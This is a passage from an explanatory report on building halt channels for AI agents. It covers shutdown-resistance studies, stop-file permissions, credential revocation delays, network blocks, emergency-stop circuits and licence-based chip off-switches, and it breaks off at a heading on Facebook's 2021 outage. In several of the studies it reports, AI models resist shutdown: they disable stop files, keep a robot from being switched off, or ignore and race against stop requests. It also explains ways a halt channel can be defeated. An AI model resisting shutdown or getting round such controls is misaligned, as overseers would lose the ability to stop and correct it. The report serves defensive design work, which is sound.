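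Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but objects to drawing broad conclusions from a single task in a single study, especially one that involved no serious harm. Some resistance persisted despite instructions, but most of it came from Grok 4, and clearer wording might have removed it.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether the wording of instructions affected models' resistance to shutdown. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared, including in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Models also complied fully when the shutdown was due only after the task had ended. These results suggest that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, although the researchers do not rule out self-preservation. The cause matters less for building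 a halt channel than for the debate about AI motives, because an agent that disables its stop file keeps running whether it is confused or defiant. Even when an instruction is clear, an agent can lose track of it during a long task.

In February 2026, Palisade Research tested whether a model controlling a robot dog would resist being shut down (*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*). The dog patrolled a room that contained a red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the simulated rate but did not bring it to zero. Ten physical trials are too few for a precise estimate, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The setup had a clear design flaw, because the physical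 button worked through software that the model could change.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) placed 21 agents in more realistic scenarios, set in simulated workplaces such as a busy hospital, where each agent had a safe and a risky way to solve a problem. In scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions, agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% in those that tempted them to take shortcuts. A risky action could be a lie or a leak of private data, so the 15.8% is not a rate of disabling shutdown controls and should not be compared directly with the result of the maths experiment.

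*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by inserting stop requests into recordings of software work. The seven models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

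In some failures, the agent treated a stop message as a deadline. When the model Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A stop message should therefore avoid giving a reason that sounds like a call to hurry.

Without the signature check, failures on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. In most failures without the check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An outsider may therefore find it easy to stop a model that readily obeys unsigned text.

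These tests measured only obedience, because the models couldn't tamper with the stop mechanism. The best models' low failure rates are encouraging, but they don't justify giving an agent write access to its own stop file.

### Keeping the channel out of the agent's reach

Making the stop file read-only is not enough. On Linux and macOS, permission to delete a file normally comes from the folder that holds it, so an agent that can write to the folder can remove a file it cannot edit. The agent's account must therefore have no write access to:

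- the stop file or heartbeat file, and the folders above it
- the supervisor's program, settings and log
- the service manager's settings for the agent and the supervisor
- the system clock, if the supervisor uses it to judge the age of a heartbeat

The agent also needs to run without administrator rights, which override all these restrictions. Control of the machine's container software, which runs programs in isolated compartments, often gives the agent equivalent power. Many people run agents under their own account, where the agent can usually change any file they can. A stop file there protects against a runaway loop but not against an agent that interferes with it.

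If its permissions are set correctly, a local stop file can halt an agent even when a network failure has cut off remote controls, but it cannot stop sub-agents on other machines. The file, the supervisor and the agent also share an operating system, so an agent that gains administrator rights through a security flaw can disable the whole channel, and stopping it then requires a control outside the machine.

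## Revoking credentials and cutting network access

To send money, delete mail or change a customer's records, an agent usually needs services that run on other machines, and those services accept its requests only while its credentials are valid. An operator can stop the agent from outside, even if it has taken over its own machine, by revoking the credentials or blocking its network connections. Revocation can take a few seconds to a day to have full effect, and the agent can keep working until then.

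### How services check a credential

Agents' credentials are mostly API keys and access tokens. An API key works like a long-lived password, and the service looks it up each time the agent presents it. An access token is short-lived. The agent gets one by proving its identity to a login service, such as Microsoft Entra or Okta. The token contains the agent's permissions and an expiry time, and the login service signs it cryptographically so that any other service can check it without contacting the login service. When the token expires, the agent gets another by presenting a longer-lived refresh token. A session is the period of access that follows one sign-in.

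A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time can do so offline, which is fast and works even when the login service is down. But revoking a token changes neither, so the service will keep accepting it until it expires. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its platform for software teams. Tokens there generally last an hour, and the platform may take up to that long to detect that an account has been deleted.

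A service can close this gap by checking the token with the login service before every action, but this adds a network request each time. Or the login service can notify other services when it revokes access. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Microsoft's system of this kind, continuous access evaluation, which became generally available in January 2022.

Nobody can revoke temporary credentials from Amazon Web Services (AWS) before they expire. However, AWS checks their permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, so the operator can add a rule that denies them all access. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the rule affects everyone using the same role (a shared set of permissions) but not anyone who signs in afterwards. Each agent should therefore have its own role, and the operator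 must also stop the agent from signing in again.

### How long a revocation takes to spread

A revoked credential can keep working for a while even if the service looks up every credential, because large providers keep copies of their permission records on many servers and an update takes time to reach them all. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay by deleting a key and sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. In ten trials, the last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

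Google's console had meanwhile removed the key from view and told the user it no longer worked. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Other types of Google credentials expired much faster in the same tests, so a builder can halt an agent faster by using one of those instead.

The table applies these and other delays to the harm budget's payment agent, which makes 30 wrongful payments a minute. It includes the delays that Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives for permission changes, and Microsoft's delays for services that use continuous access evaluation.

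| Change | Time to take full effect | Payments in that time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an AWS access key | About 4 seconds | 2 | Leon |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 2 or 3 | Leon |
| Delete a new-format Gemini key | About 1 minute | 30 | Leon |
| Edit a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | 60 to 210 or more | Google Cloud |
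| Disable a Microsoft account | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 450 | Microsoft |
| Delete an ordinary Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | 240 to 690 | Leon |
| Change a Microsoft access policy or group | Up to 1 day | Up to 43,200 | Microsoft |

A security researcher found that an AWS key kept working for four seconds after it was deleted and could be used in that time to create new credentials. An operator should therefore check for new credentials after deleting the old ones.

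Removing an agent from a group that has access is a particularly slow way to stop it. At Google, the change typically takes several minutes but can take hours, and removals generally take longer than additions. Microsoft advises administrators who need an immediate effect to revoke the user's sessions explicitly. Emergency instructions should therefore name the exact operation, because "remove the agent's access" could mean any of the operations in the table.

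Because continuous access evaluation relies on notifications to end access, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether the longer lifetime is always a good idea. If a notification never arrived, an agent with a fresh 28-hour token could make up to 50,400 payments before the token expired. The system also covers only some services and excludes guest accounts, so the builder needs to check that it covers the services the agent uses.

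### Leases and what they cost

A short-lived token acts as a lease because the agent loses access unless the login service renews it. Suppose an operator revokes the payment agent's access just after the agent receives a new token, and the bank checks tokens without contacting the login service. At 30 payments a minute and $200 each, the agent can make up to 1,800 further payments ($360,000) with a 60-minute token, or 150 ($30,000) with a 5-minute token.

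*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) also suggests capping the number of operations that a credential allows. A token good for 20 payments would limit the loss to $4,000 however long it lasted, but the bank would have to keep a count, which it can't do with an offline check alone.

The drawback of short-lived tokens is that an outage of the login service halts every agent, including the useful ones. Suppose agents renew their tokens halfway through each token's lifetime. When the login service fails, an agent with a 5-minute token has between 2.5 and 5 minutes of access left, and one with a 60-minute token has between 30 and 60. A 20-minute outage would stop every agent with a 5-minute token and none with a 60-minute token.

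Short leases also add work for the login service. A thousand agents that each renew halfway to expiry make about 33 requests a minute with 60-minute tokens and 400 with 5-minute leases. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes 5-minute tokens as viable for transactions that finish quickly, but notes that each refresh adds delay. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes before it built its notification system, and found that they made services less reliable "without eliminating risks".

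### The AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud providers separate the systems that change resources (the control plane) from those that keep existing resources running (the data plane). Revoking an agent's access uses the control plane, while the agent's ordinary work uses the data plane. An outage that affects only the control plane can therefore leave the agent working and the operator unable to stop it.

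At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, an error in AWS's automation left its Northern Virginia region without a working network address for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. Agents on those servers could have carried on with tasks that did not need the failed services, but many of their operators could not have signed in to AWS's management website, where logins failed at an increased rate until 1:25 a.m. The service that issues temporary credentials had errors until 1:19 a.m. and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m.

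The outage provides only partial evidence of whether customers could still change permissions. AWS says its permission service, IAM, was impaired during the first hour and a half, but does not report how many changes failed. Elsewhere, AWS explains that IAM has one control plane for all commercial regions, located in Northern Virginia, and that customers may be unable to change or remove permissions if a network failure cuts it off. Meanwhile, long-term keys would keep working indefinitely, and programs could obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.

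Clearer evidence comes from a smaller incident in January 2025, when requests to change IAM failed intermittently but existing credentials were unaffected, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2025). The incident lasted about an hour. Account-wide restrictions are not an independent backup, because AWS Organizations, the service that sets them, is controlled from the same region as IAM, according to AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*.

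Shutting down the agent's server might not have worked in October either. AWS's management system holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. When a lease expired, the virtual servers on that machine kept running, but operators lost control of them because none could change state until the machine had a new lease.

Recovery was slow as well. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., so many machines needed leases at once that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they did not restore the last leases until 5:28 a.m. A large fleet of agents on short leases could cause a similar backlog, so each agent should renew at a slightly different time and wait longer after each failed attempt.

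AWS's *Appendix A* advises customers not to rely on the IAM control plane in an emergency. It recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance, attaching its permissions and locking its credentials in a vault. That may let someone log in during an outage, but the administrator still can't change permissions while the control plane is down. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends writing the blocking rule ahead of time and adding the user's name when needed. This saves time when the control plane is working, but adding the name changes the rule, so it can't be done while the control plane is down.

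A more robust arrangement avoids changes altogether by having the agent get temporary credentials from a small program that the operator runs outside the agent's reach. To halt the agent, the operator switches the program off, and the agent loses access when its current credentials expire. This works only if the agent has no long-term key and no other way to get credentials.

### Failing open and failing closed

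When a service can't check whether a credential is still valid, it must either accept the credential (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). During an outage, a service that checks tokens offline fails open until the token expires, then fails closed.

Whether to fail closed depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the payment agent does $6,000 of damage a minute when it malfunctions, and halting a healthy one costs $50 a minute in late payments. Failing closed is cheaper if the chance that the operator is trying to stop the agent during the outage is above about 0.8% (50 ÷ 6,050). That chance may be higher than it seems, because the outage and the need to stop the agent can have the same cause. For example, an intruder who controls the agent may also block the revocation.

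The answer can differ for each action, even when one agent performs them all.

| Action | If the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search public web pages | Fail open | A wrong decision does little harm |
| Send a payment | Fail closed | A late payment is usually cheaper than a wrongful one |
| Route emergency calls | Fail open for a few minutes and alert a person | A sudden stop could cost lives |
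| Delete customer records | Fail closed | The deletion can wait |

Services also need a rule for when a revocation check returns a wrong answer. AWS had designed its support site to fail open by bypassing a subsystem that held account information if its responses were unsuccessful. In October, the subsystem returned invalid data instead, and the site failed closed, locking out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m. Builders should test the revocation check with false, outdated and missing answers.

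### What revocation misses

A service can confirm receiving a revocation without enforcing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that pass an agent's requests to its tools. Two receivers each had to forward revocations to four of the gateways, and a network rule cut one receiver off from its four. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, yet in each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 later calls took effect. The proportion reflects how the experiment assigned calls to gateways, so it doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice.

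A repeat of the test used a live agent that could choose its next step after each reply. When the revocation was acknowledged but not enforced, the gateways allowed 344 further calls, 145 of which changed files or databases. When it was enforced, they refused all 31 further calls.

Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden change has appeared at any of them during a set period. An operator can apply the same standard by checking each service's own records for new changes. Trying the revoked credential once is not enough, because some of Google's servers accepted a deleted key for minutes while others rejected it.

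Revoking an agent's credentials also may not stop work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that reserves something at an outside provider and leaves a message in a queue to complete the reservation. Even after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the agent's process exit, another program can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

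One proposed remedy is for each service to check, just before an action takes effect, whether the authority behind it has been withdrawn. In a small simulated test, a scheduled action still went through after only a cancellation or only a revocation, but not when the service made this final check. The method needs every service to cooperate. If one can't supply the necessary evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and an operator should assume the agent may still be acting.

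Sub-agents make the chain longer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual system in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. That would be a large improvement if services adopted it, but South describes revocation along such chains as largely unsolved.

Operators can't revoke credentials they don't know about. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) cites a report by the security company Orchid, which found that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts were set up inside individual applications, beyond the reach of standard identity tools. Orchid sells software to address this problem, so the figure warrants some caution. But an agent that can search files and email may well find a forgotten password and use it.

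A token vault reduces this risk. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that keep the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them, so the operator can revoke access by cancelling the reference. This doesn't stop the agent from using passwords it finds elsewhere or accounts it has opened at other firms. The operator's login service can't disable those accounts either, so the emergency instructions should list whom to call at each firm and what proof of ownership the firm will require.

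### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents, but the products stop different things. Okta, which provides login services, advertises manual deactivation as an "instant kill switch" that prevents new token requests. Okta's support instructions describe three separate steps: disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them too.

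The procedure therefore has a fourth step, which someone in a hurry could easily miss. If each step takes 30 seconds, the payment agent makes 60 payments before the administrator finishes, and more if its bank checks tokens offline. A script that performs all four steps would help. Disabling an authorisation server that several agents share would also stop the other agents from getting new tokens.

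Okta has separately announced a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents, which it says can "instantly revoke all access tokens". A buyer should ask Okta and other suppliers which services act on a revocation signal and how quickly. According to GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another agent gateway, an agent keeps its valid tokens until they expire, even after an administrator permanently revokes the agent.

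Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that works at the gateway. MuleSoft says an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, and every gateway in the system will then refuse the agent's traffic. One command restores the agent to its earlier state, which MuleSoft argues makes people less afraid of a false alarm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the company's claim that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This can be true only for traffic that must pass through the gateways. If the agent also holds a key that works directly with a service, the operator must also revoke it.

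In November, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced a switch that controls an agent's access to AI models. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls for identities, cloud systems and individual computers are not yet ready. As with any halt at the model, scheduled jobs and tool calls already requested can still run.

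### Blocking the network

A network block stops the agent's traffic whatever credentials the agent uses, including ones nobody knew it had. The block should be outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't change it. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents separately from the machine they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary.

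How quickly a network block stops an agent depends on the kind of block. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so an agent already connected to a bank could keep sending payments until the operator closes that connection too. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker than a list of permitted ones, because the agent may reach the same service through an address that nobody thought to forbid.

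Network blocks can also depend on a cloud provider's control plane. During the AWS outage, a backlog in the system that distributes network settings delayed connections for newly started servers until 10:36 a.m. AWS does not report similar delays for firewall rules on running servers, but an operator who depends on such rules should find out how the provider delivers them. A safer design sends all the agent's traffic through one relay that the operator controls and gives the agent no other route. The operator can then cut the agent off by switching off the relay, without any change at the provider, and the agent also loses access if the relay crashes.

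A network block doesn't stop much of what revocation also fails to stop, including queued jobs and sub-agents elsewhere, and the agent can still damage files on its own machine. A careless block can also keep a revocation from taking effect. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the fault that kept four gateways open was a network rule that kept the revocation from reaching them. The operator should block the agent's traffic but leave open the paths that carry revocations, logs and the cleanup software's requests.

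## Interlocks, power cutoffs and controls built into chips

Revoking credentials or blocking a network stops an agent only if some other computer enforces the order. Cutting the electricity requires no login or software, and machine builders have used this kind of stop for decades. Cutting power works well when the agent runs in one place. For AI systems that run in many places, researchers have proposed chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run, but these are still only designs.

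### How an emergency stop circuit works

The red button on a factory robot does not send a stop signal. It interrupts a current that keeps the robot running. A typical circuit works as follows:

1. A safety relay, a device built only for this job, sends current to the button and back through two separate loops of wire.
2. The button has one contact in each loop. The contacts are "normally closed", meaning that current flows through them while nobody is pressing the button.
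3. While current returns on both loops, the relay keeps two contactors closed. These are heavy switches, one after the other, in the power supply to the robot's motors.
4. Pressing the button forces both contacts apart. The current stops, the relay releases the contactors, and springs pull them open. The motors lose power even if one contactor sticks.
5. The button latches, so it stays down until someone twists or pulls it out. Someone must then reset the relay and give a separate command to start the robot.

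A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot just as pressing the button does. If the contacts were normally open, passing current only when someone pressed the button, a cut wire would go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the robot didn't stop.

A short circuit can carry current around a normally closed contact, keeping the loop live even when someone presses the button. Because there is a second loop, the robot still stops if only one opens, and the relay will not reset until someone repairs the fault. The relay also checks that both contactors have opened, because their contacts can weld together. Most software channels have no comparable check that a stop has worked.

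An interlock uses the same loops to stop a machine when some condition no longer holds. For example, a switch on the gate of a robot's cage can break the current when someone opens the gate.

A builder can use the contactors to switch power to a computer instead of a motor. One button can then perform a category 0 stop by cutting power to both the agent's server and the relay that carries its network traffic. For a category 1 stop, some safety relays have a delayed output that gives the agent program a few seconds' warning before the contactors open.

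### Hardware watchdogs

A hardware watchdog is a watchdog timer on a separate circuit with its own clock, so it keeps counting when the supervisor or the operating system freezes. If no program resets it in time, it restarts the machine or cuts its power. If the limit is 30 seconds, the payment agent from the earlier examples could make 15 more payments, worth $3,000, after its supervisor freezes.

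Most watchdogs restart the computer, which is wrong for a halt channel because the service manager may start the agent again as soon as the machine has booted. The builder should either connect the watchdog to a latching relay that keeps the power off, or set the machine to start without the agent.

The supervisor should reset the watchdog timer, and only after confirming that it can read the stop file and list the agent's processes. If the operating system resets the timer automatically, the watchdog shows only that the operating system is running. An agent with administrator rights could still reset the timer itself. An external watchdog that takes its reset signal from a different machine prevents this.

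### Flight termination systems

If a rocket veers towards a town, someone must be able to end the flight even when the guidance computer has failed. A flight termination system does this by shutting down the engines or breaking up the vehicle. On a drone, it may cut the motors or release a parachute. The system has its own receivers, batteries and wiring, usually duplicated so that either set can end the flight. Some systems also end the flight if they lose the command signal for a set time.

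US launch rules require such a system on the most hazardous flights to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which means the evidence must support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 3,000 consecutive successes (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05), so engineers rely on component tests and redundancy.

Duplication works only if the chains are independent. Two independent chains that each work 97% of the time both fail in 0.09% of cases (0.03 × 0.03), which is within the 0.1% limit. But if both draw on one battery that fails once in 500 uses, the battery alone makes both fail in 0.2% of cases, twice the limit.

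The nearest equivalent for an agent is a remotely controlled power switch that has its own battery and mobile connection, and whose credentials are not stored anywhere on the agent's network. It is far cheaper than a rocket's system, but it is a small computer, so an intruder who can change its program can disable it.

### Triton and the loss of independence

Many industrial plants have a safety controller, separate from the equipment that runs the process, which shuts the process down when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes malware used in the Middle East, which the security company found in mid-November 2017. The malware, now usually called Triton, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers and let attackers replace their safety logic. An altered controller could let a dangerous process continue while the operators believed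 they were protected.

According to Dragos, the malware depended on how the plant had set up the controller, not on an inherent vulnerability in the product. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that safety controllers are supposed to run independently of a plant's other equipment, but this one was connected to the operations network. A physical key should have provided a second barrier. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains that the controller accepts new programs only when the key is turned to "program". The key was in that position during the attack.

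According to Threatpost's *Understanding Triton and the Missing Final Stage of the Attack*, the Triton malware ended up triggering a safety shutdown at the plant. But attackers who can rewrite the safety logic could also have prevented a shutdown.

After the attack, Schneider Electric told customers to keep the safety network isolated, to turn the key to "program" only while configuring the controller, and to remove the key when they finished, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The same advice suits any programmable part of an agent's halt channel, such as a supervisor's machine or a remote power switch. Updates should require someone to turn a key or move a jumper on the device itself. This slows security fixes, because someone has to visit every device. A simple electromechanical relay avoids the problem because it has no program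 to replace.

### Cutting power to computers

Few methods of stopping an AI agent on a single machine work as well as cutting the power. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND on how to stop an AI system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." This would have worked on Summer Yue's Mac mini, which has no battery, but an agent on a laptop would have kept deleting on battery power.

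Servers usually have two power supplies on separate feeds, so pulling one cable leaves the server running. Many racks have power strips with outlets that an operator can switch off remotely, but the operator must switch off both of a server's outlets to stop it. The strips' controls should be on a network that the agent cannot reach, because otherwise the agent may be able to turn its server back on.

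A data centre keeps running when its building's mains supply is switched off, because batteries take over at once and generators usually start before the batteries run down. To stop the servers, power has to be cut between them and the batteries. An emergency power-off button does this for a whole room, and often cuts power to the cooling too. Its main purpose is to protect people from fire and electric shock.

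Such a broad cut also stops every other customer's work in the room. People have pressed these buttons by accident, for example by mistaking one for a door release. The servers lose any unsaved data, which can include the last log entries before the halt, and some equipment may not restart. To preserve the evidence, the agent's server should immediately send each log entry to a machine on a different power supply.

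A company that rents its servers normally cannot press the power cutoff button itself. Feldgoise and colleagues advise working out who owns each means of intervention and how to contact them. The emergency instructions for a rented server should therefore include the data centre's phone number.

Agents stopped by a power cut also tend to restart on their own. Many servers switch on automatically when the supply returns, so the builder should set the agent's server to stay off. In a cluster, a group of machines that share work, the management software is designed to keep users from noticing failures, so it may respond to a power cut by starting the agent on another machine, possibly in another city. Before cutting the power, an operator should set that software to run zero copies of the agent.

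| Where the agent runs | Does a power cut stop it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | Yes | Whether it can lose power safely, and whether the cut includes its battery |
| One desktop computer | Yes | Whether it restarts when power returns |
| One laptop | Only if the cut includes the battery | How to force it off |
| One server in a rack | Yes, if both feeds are off | Whether software will start a copy elsewhere |
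| A service in several data centres | No, unless every site loses power | Who can stop the software that starts new copies |
| A local program using a hosted model | Yes, at the program's machine | Jobs and sub-agents on other machines |

The most capable AI systems are in the second-to-last row. Axios notes that they run across many computers, so cutting power at one point would not stop them. Vermeer calls a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do", although he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

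### Chips that stop without a licence

One way to stop computers in many places is to build a control into their processors. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced the idea of doing this with a licence. It proposed a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would block the chip from operating without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The most immediate aim was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. The same mechanism could also be used to halt a dangerous AI system.

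Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It relies on an expiring permission because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which it will use only once.
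2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's essential work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

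An attacker who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Stealing a secret from the chip would not help, because the main design stores only the public key needed to check signatures. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

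This would be a slow way to stop an agent. If a licence covers a day's work and the authority refuses to renew it, the payment agent could still make as many as 43,200 payments, worth $8.64 million. Stopping it could take more than a day, because the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, and a chip running at a tenth of full speed would take ten times as long to use it up. Hall reports a faster proposal from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, in which each chip must receive a message every minute. That would limit the agent to about 30 payments, or $6,000, but any network fault lasting over a minute would stop every chip it affected.

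Petrie's allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, and the chip cannot work again without a new licence. An operator could use this to keep chips shut down even after the power returns. After an ordinary blackout, however, every chip in the data centre would also need a new licence, perhaps while the network was still down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. The long licences would not help a chip that had lost power, so a data centre would need one of the backups.

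Slowing a chip down is a milder option than shutting it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) criticises full shutdown because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. In the paper's simulations of an NVIDIA A100 chip, cutting a memory-system resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at the lower speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

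Slowing the chip reduces harm only if the model's computing speed limits how fast the agent acts. If it does, cutting chip speed by 80% would take the payment agent from 30 payments a minute to 6. If the agent spends most of its time waiting for the bank, the cut would make little difference.

### What exists today

Chips already sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the necessary security features, according to CNAS. iPhones, for example, use such features to block unauthorised apps. An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimated that new firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) could enable some existing AI chips to support licensing within a year. The H100 appeared to have the required features.

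Commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to harden them. Ansari considers embedded off-switches plausible but notes that they have no working prototype, and cites an estimate that chips with such controls would take a further four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even then, older chips without the controls would keep working for a long time.

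NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Current US legislation concentrates on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of checking whether anyone has diverted them illegally. Periodic inspections could be enough under the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

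The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Congress may add this bill and two other chip-security bills to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed using the defence bill to pass a group of bills that restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

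NVIDIA has announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

Location tracking could also become a way to stop chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to function. A chip that lost contact with the tracking system would then stop, even if it had never moved.

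### Who would hold the keys

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by refusing to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central authority that grants or denies renewals based on current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. Anyone who copied its signing key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

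The number of required signatures affects both security and reliability. Suppose five governments each hold a key.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that must refuse in order to stop the chips | Governments that can be unreachable without stopping the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft hardest and an emergency stop easiest, but it also means that any one government can shut down everyone's chips, either by refusing to sign or because a local outage prevents it from signing. Ansari notes that proposals for joint control have not settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

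The main political obstacle is the potential abuse of this power. Many states would not accept chips that a foreign government could disable in a dispute, and some already suspect that they have such chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA again denied that its chips contain backdoors after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged ones, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

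NVIDIA objects mainly on security grounds. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 in which researchers found serious flaws. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip had a built-in way for the government to read private communications, whereas a licence need not reveal any data, and CNAS rejects secret monitoring and back doors. But NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure applies to licensing too, because Petrie's thousands of blocks, which protect against tampering with a chip, all depend on the same signing authority.

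NVIDIA also points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a mistaken shutdown could endanger lives. CNAS would limit licensing mainly to data-centre chips, which should spare most such equipment. A hospital whose software runs in the cloud would still be at risk, because the licence applies to the chip regardless of whose work it runs.

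## Comparing the channels by what they share, and combining them

An operator may be able to stop an agent by killing its program, revoking its credentials or blocking its network traffic. If all three methods require the same company login, an outage of the login service leaves the operator with none. Experienced engineers can easily overlook such dependencies, as two large network outages show. In both, the tools for repairing the fault depended on the network that had failed.

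### Facebook's outage of October 2021

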